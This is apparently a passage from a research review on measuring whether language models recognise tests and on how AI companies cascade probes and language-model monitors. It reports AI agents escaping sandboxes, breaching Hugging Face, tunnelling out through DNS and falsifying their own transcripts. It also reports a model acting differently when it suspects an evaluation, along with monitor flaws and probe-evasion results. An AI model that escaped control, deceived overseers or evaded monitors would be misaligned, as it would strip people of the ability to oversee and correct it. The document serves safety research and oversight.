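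The sign appeared in 99.7% of the model's answers to MMLU questions and 5.0% of its replies to HarmBench. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation, and the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison when the prompt said that it was not. The sign therefore depends on more than the format of the question, but it is an imperfect label for recognition. It matched the original model's remarks about test-like questions fairly well, but not that model's remarks about the purpose of a request. It also stayed rare in tests with tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

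The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They built every detector on the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Besides probes, they tried the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation would promote if it passed through the remaining layers, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. In the table, BBH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers are collections for studying evaluation awareness.

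| Detector (AUROC) | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from 16 prompt pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 |
| Probe from the original model's remarks | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 |

The BBH scores mean little because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. No method was reliable on the other three datasets, even though the last three rows show the best of 10 probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings, respectively. Detectors fitted to the fine-tuned model might have done better, but someone auditing a real model would have no sign to fit them to.

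### Suppressing awareness

Steering can avoid the labelling problem. If researchers can make a model act as though nobody is testing it, they can measure its behaviour without knowing which tests it recognised. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently in evaluations and in deployment, so they knew what its deployment behaviour should look like. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model wrote type hints (notes in Python code on what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model to act as if it were deployed reduced the type hints, as a successful intervention should.

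That model had learned to treat any contact with one fictional company as an evaluation, so its cue was unusually clear-cut. Donnelly and colleagues applied a vector from Hua and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs to their own model. On HarmBench, steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the section sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. This is the direction in the first row of the table, so steering with it could change the sign's frequency even on datasets where the direction couldn't predict the sign. On MMLU, however, steering towards deployment only reduced the rate from 99.7% to 90.6%, while one line in the system prompt reduced it to 0.1%. A steered model may still recognise the test when the cues are strong.

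In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, steering models towards evaluation made them talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers did not measure misconduct, which Anthropic's audits examine.

Anthropic built vectors for Claude Opus 4.6 by contrasting a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched control prompt, then steered against them at every layer. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little. Suppressing awareness of testing increased deception more sharply in the later Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, which Anthropic called moderately concerning.

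Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same with real users, and the test scores would be accurate. A third possibility is that the vector increased misuse by damaging the model's safety behaviour rather than by removing its suspicion, since steering towards harmless traits has weakened refusals in other models. Testing random vectors with the same side effects would be a minimum control for this.

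### Turning activations into text

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to name the property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. A verbalizer $V$ receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description of it in words. A reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, and ordinary regression trains the reconstructor, to reduce the average error

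$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(V(h))\big\|^2$$

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the descriptions account for 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the paper reached 60% to 80%.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers start both as copies of the model under study, train them first on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise drift during later training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

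The NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6 contained signs of test awareness that the model had not written down. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

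To measure how common this was, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if a language-model grader found a reference to a test in at least one description. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach gives the rate as 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on conversations with real users.

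The 5% threshold is low, because a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags just one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated the noise level from 50 transcripts of real coding work. The grader flagged two of them, both about designing evaluations. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from below 1% to about 14%. The result for SWE-bench Verified is therefore much more convincing than a result just above the threshold.

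The NLA also misses some cases where the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned this suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because the NLA described only 50 tokens sampled from a reply of several thousand, but even its descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't reflect the suspicion.

### How does anyone know the description is true?

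NLA descriptions often include made-up details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage never mentioned. According to The Decoder, claims about the general topic were correct about 64% of the time, while specific details such as quotations or numbers were correct only 24% of the time. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes.

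Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes than to details. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because recurring claims about the text were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Neither rule has been validated for claims about beliefs.

For evaluation awareness, they made three changes that should alter the model's belief and checked whether the NLA's measurement followed:

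- They compared evaluations with real use, and the measured rate was generally higher on evaluations.
- They steered the model towards and away from awareness. The rate rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried, including some where the text never mentioned a test.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. A chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

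These checks make it unlikely that the NLA invents test awareness at random, but they don't rule out that it mistakes recognition of a benchmark's format for awareness. Real use and rewritten prompts both look less like benchmarks. The grader was meant to ignore descriptions of format alone, but it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as test awareness. A model can recognise the style of a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it. The steering check doesn't change the format, but it shows only that the NLA can detect awareness that researchers have added. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

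The researchers tested a different belief more directly. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public API. Still, changing "safety evaluation" to "ordinary request" in the same way and then counting misconduct would be a good test of the NLA's descriptions of a model suspecting it is being tested.

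### Combining the evidence on Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in only 2.3% of AISI's cases, so its text alone would suggest that it took most tests for real use. The NLA results and its answers when AISI asked make that hard to believe, but they don't show that recognising a test affected its behaviour. The steering experiment suggests that it did, but can't show by itself whether the model had any awareness of being tested for steering to suppress.

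The NLA can help show whether steering against test awareness increases misconduct by suppressing that awareness or by damaging the model. Anthropic's audit applied this steering on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, both the model's text and the NLA showed almost no awareness even without steering, so a rise in misconduct there would more likely come from damage caused by the steering vector. On the other three, both measures of awareness fell steadily as steering grew stronger. If misconduct rose only on those three, suppressed awareness would be the likelier explanation. This comparison depends on steering having stopped the model from recognising the test as well as from mentioning it, but according to thezvi's summary of the system card, unspoken awareness changed little by some measures.

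The NLA results also bear on Anthropic's two readings of the increase in misuse. If Opus 4.6 routinely recognised misuse by checking whether a request was a test, signs of this should also appear on real harmful requests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts among their controls, and the NLA detected little test awareness in the controls. This favours the more worrying reading, that the model is somewhat more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. The question is still open, though, because the NLA missed cases on the blackmail test.

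## How are the methods combined in practice, and at what cost?

A developer who monitors live traffic may have millions of transcripts to check, and having a capable language model read them all is expensive. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheaper detector screens every transcript and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive detector. The systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described use probes to screen the transcripts and language models to read those the probes flag.

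### OpenAI's monitoring system

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had first bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour but was not running them on those evaluations.

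OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's monitoring system. Activation classifiers run at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to language models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work, though this varied widely between workloads. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had moved a lot of compute to the new monitoring systems.

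OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers. The first consists of probes tuned to catch as many bad cases as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. In the second, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. If this model finds something suspicious, the third layer, an investigating agent, reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a final automated layer compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a person.

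OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. Traffic from frontier reinforcement learning runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the second layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they flagged too much of this traffic to save any work.

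In August, OpenAI named frontier training runs and internal deployments of frontier models as its highest-risk workloads. Much of that work therefore now depends on language models reading text, although Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating text than its predecessor's did.

False alarms also take up people's time. Because of them, OpenAI can't keep alerts active around the clock for every workload, Diario TI reports. Only alerts about frontier training can reach staff at night. Alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off, and the rest go out during working hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes.

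OpenAI leaves the reward for flagged training runs unchanged and keeps the runs in the training data, because a penalty could teach the model to misbehave without writing about it in its chain of thought. Another drawback is therefore that a model that cheats successfully still gets its reward.

### The replay of the Hugging Face incident

To test the new system, OpenAI ran it on the behaviour recorded in July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result.

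OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so the replay is closer to a test on training data than to one on new data. The replay also covers only one incident and doesn't measure false alarms. The reported result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the probes or the language models detected the escape first.

A case from September is better evidence because nobody staged it. During a training run, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment through DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the cases a monitor caught can't show how many it missed, and OpenAI has published no detection rates. The company says only that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models,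 partly because it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol.

### Did OpenAI look inside its models?

Critics claimed in September that OpenAI used no internal methods, and the reports on the July incident give some grounds for this. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched OpenAI's 51-page report and the 91-page report by METR, the evaluation organisation, and found no occurrence of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

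However, the criticism was already wrong about OpenAI's monitoring in general. OpenAI had described its activation classifiers on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, adds that it had used such classifiers against cyber misuse since GPT-5.6. The criticism fits the incident itself much better, because the monitors were off at the time and neither report describes any analysis of activations afterwards.

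The limitations of the methods may be part of the reason. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. A probe can quickly warn about one property, but that is a very different task from reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

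Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed similar cascades to detect misuse by customers. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes use all of a model's layers and cover both the user's message and the reply. They are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they did well when testers tried to get past them. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer, cover only the input and are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method that Google DeepMind tested.

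The two results are hard to compare because requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to tell from legitimate requests. Neither cascade addresses misalignment, so the results don't show whether a model could learn during reinforcement learning to evade the probes.

The high-stakes probes matched medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the compute, and Google DeepMind's best probes did about as well as prompted Gemini models. Because probes use so little compute, even a mediocre one is worth running first if it filters out most of the harmless traffic without missing many bad cases.

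### A cascade in numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 interactions, of which 100 are bad. A probe with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% flags some of them, and a language model reads the flagged transcripts. The language model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

The probe flags 95 of the bad interactions and 2% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 19,998. The reader therefore receives 20,093 transcripts. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it catches

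$$100 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5$$

bad interactions and raises

$$999{,}900 \times 0.02 \times 0.005 \approx 100$$

false alarms. About 46% of the alarms are right. The table compares this with simpler arrangements, and with a cascade that also sends the reader a random 5% of unflagged traffic, as OpenAI does.

| Arrangement | Transcripts read | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
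|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Reader alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Probe, then reader | About 20,100 | 85 or 86 | About 100 | 46% |
| Probe, then reader, plus the random 5% | About 69,100 | 86 | About 345 | 20% |

The cascade misses four or five more bad cases than the reader alone, but it cuts the amount of reading by 98% and the number of false alarms from 5,000 to 100. For a team that has to investigate every alarm, the drop in false alarms may matter more than the saving in compute.

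The random sample more than triples the amount of reading and catches on average only 0.2 more bad cases per million interactions. It is useful mainly for estimating how many bad cases the probe misses. The probe misses 5 per million interactions, and a twentieth of those reach the reader, so the developer would see about one missed case for every 4 million interactions. If bad cases are this rare, estimating the probe's miss rate with any precision would take hundreds of millions of interactions.

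Suppose that reading an interaction takes half as much compute as producing it. Reading every interaction would then add 50% to the developer's inference compute. The cascade would add 1%, or about 3.5% with the random sample, plus the small amount the probe uses. OpenAI's estimate of 20% is much higher. OpenAI's later layers do more than read a transcript once, and its probes may flag much more than 2% of the traffic.

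The probe in the example is also better than some real ones. The best probe in the high-stakes study caught only 43% of cases on unfamiliar data at a false positive rate of 1%. If that probe screened the interactions first, a reader could catch at most 43 of the 100 bad ones, and a reader with 90% recall would catch about 39.

### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The calculation multiplies the two detectors' rates, which is correct only if their errors are independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection as a way to reduce dependence on any single safeguard, but this works only if the layers fail on different cases.

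The probe and the reader are likely to raise false alarms on many of the same cases. When a security engineer tests her own company's network, for example, both the activations and the transcript resemble those of an attack. Suppose the reader wrongly flags 5% of the harmless cases that the probe flagged, instead of 0.5%. The cascade then raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of its alarms are right. If all 5,000 of the reader's false alarms were among the cases the probe had flagged, the share would fall to 1.7%, slightly worse than with the reader alone. The cascade would still save compute, but it would no longer reduce the work of the people who answer the alarms.

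Misses can overlap too. If the 5 bad cases that the probe misses are all among the 10 that the reader would miss, the cascade catches 90 bad cases instead of 85 or 86, because the probe no longer removes anything the reader would have caught. But the overlap makes the detectors less useful as backups for each other. If a developer ran both on everything and investigated whenever either raised an alarm, independent detectors would together miss 0.5 bad cases in 100, while detectors with overlapping misses would miss 5.

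If the reader misses the same cases as the probe, the random sample can also fail as a check on the probe. Over 400 million interactions, the sample would contain about 100 bad cases that the probe had missed. An independent reader would flag 90 of them, showing the developer that the probe has a gap, but a reader with the same blind spot would flag none. The probe would then appear to catch almost every bad case.

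Both detectors may miss a new kind of misbehaviour because nobody included it in the examples used to build or test them. If the traffic also contains 50 bad interactions of this kind and both detectors miss them all, the cascade catches 85 or 86 out of 150, or 57%, while the developer still believes the figure is 86%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that measurements from real use depend on which failures the monitors can detect.

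Some evidence suggests that probes and readers of the reasoning miss the same cases. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes caught only about 40% of the harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, which are the cases a reader is most likely to miss. There are no published figures on how much the misses overlap in OpenAI's system.

Some failures should affect a transcript reader or a probe, but not both. In the July incident, the agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An edited transcript can mislead a reader, but the edit doesn't change the activations that a probe read when the agent acted. As an example of a probe failing, Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.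 He also quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who argues that interpretability is useful as one layer of defence if it has some signal and its errors are not strongly correlated with those of other layers.

A simple cascade can lose this advantage. If a probe flags an agent whose written reasoning looks innocent, the case goes to a reader that sees only the text and dismisses the flag. The probe then saves money but never catches anything the reader would have missed. To keep the advantage, the developer could give the reader the probe's score, or send the highest-scoring cases straight to an investigator who can check network logs.

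### Is steering a safeguard?

The safeguards OpenAI lists for Astra include refusal training, classifiers and monitors that can stop a task, but not steering. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cascades use activations to detect misuse, not to change the model's behaviour. None of these systems is an example of steering as a deployed safeguard, although a company could use steering without announcing it.

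A developer might hesitate to use steering because, with the same numbers, a vector that is always on changes all 1,000,000 interactions in order to affect 100. If it spoils 1% of the harmless replies, it spoils about 10,000. Steering only when the probe raises an alarm would cut this to about 200, but would leave the bad cases that the probe misses unsteered. Stopping a task to ask the user also does some harm, and OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but a user can at least see the interruption and object.

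Anthropic has used steering in tests before release. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Henry recounts from the system card, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but wrote in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Steering it away from directions linked to that suspicion raised the rate of misbehaviour to 5% or less in most settings, and to 8% or 9% at most. Steering with random directions had no such effect. Even the highest rate was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%. Reading the model's text showed that it might have recognised the test, and steering gave a rough estimate of how much this affected the result.

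### Who can use each method?

A company that builds a model can use all three methods on it, but its customers usually can't. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* points out that a business using a closed model can see its outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not its activations, so it has to trust the provider with those. Customers often can't read the raw chain of thought either.

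Customers can still benefit from monitoring that they can't do themselves. OpenAI runs a version of its internal monitoring system on outside use of its most capable models. This version can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's own security team, but unlike the internal one, it does not routinely pass cases to people at OpenAI. It covers requests with tools made through OpenAI's Responses API, but not those made through the older Chat Completions API. Agreements not to retain a customer's data can limit how much context the monitors have.

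Anyone with enough hardware can read an open-weight model's reasoning, train probes on it and steer it. Getting enough hardware is a serious obstacle for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. As a partial substitute for probing a closed model, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and probing that instead. This could detect a dangerous request, because the request is in the input. It is much less suited to detecting what the closed model intends, because the two models may respond to the same input for different reasons.

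Outside evaluators depend on what the developer allows. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but that OpenAI employees accompanied them and they had to use company devices that never left the building.

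This access revealed problems that nobody could have found by testing the model from outside. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and two settings could have switched monitoring off for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers also estimated the system could monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. In the example cascade, 75% coverage would reduce the number of bad cases caught from 85 or 86 to about 64 if bad cases were spread evenly across the traffic. An agent that could choose where to misbehave might reduce that number much further.

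The review covered the system as of 21 July, so it doesn't show how well the expanded version works. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but Diario TI later reported that one fix was still in progress, and METR and Redwood had not verified the others. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the public summary. The evaluators were not free to disclose what it had removed.
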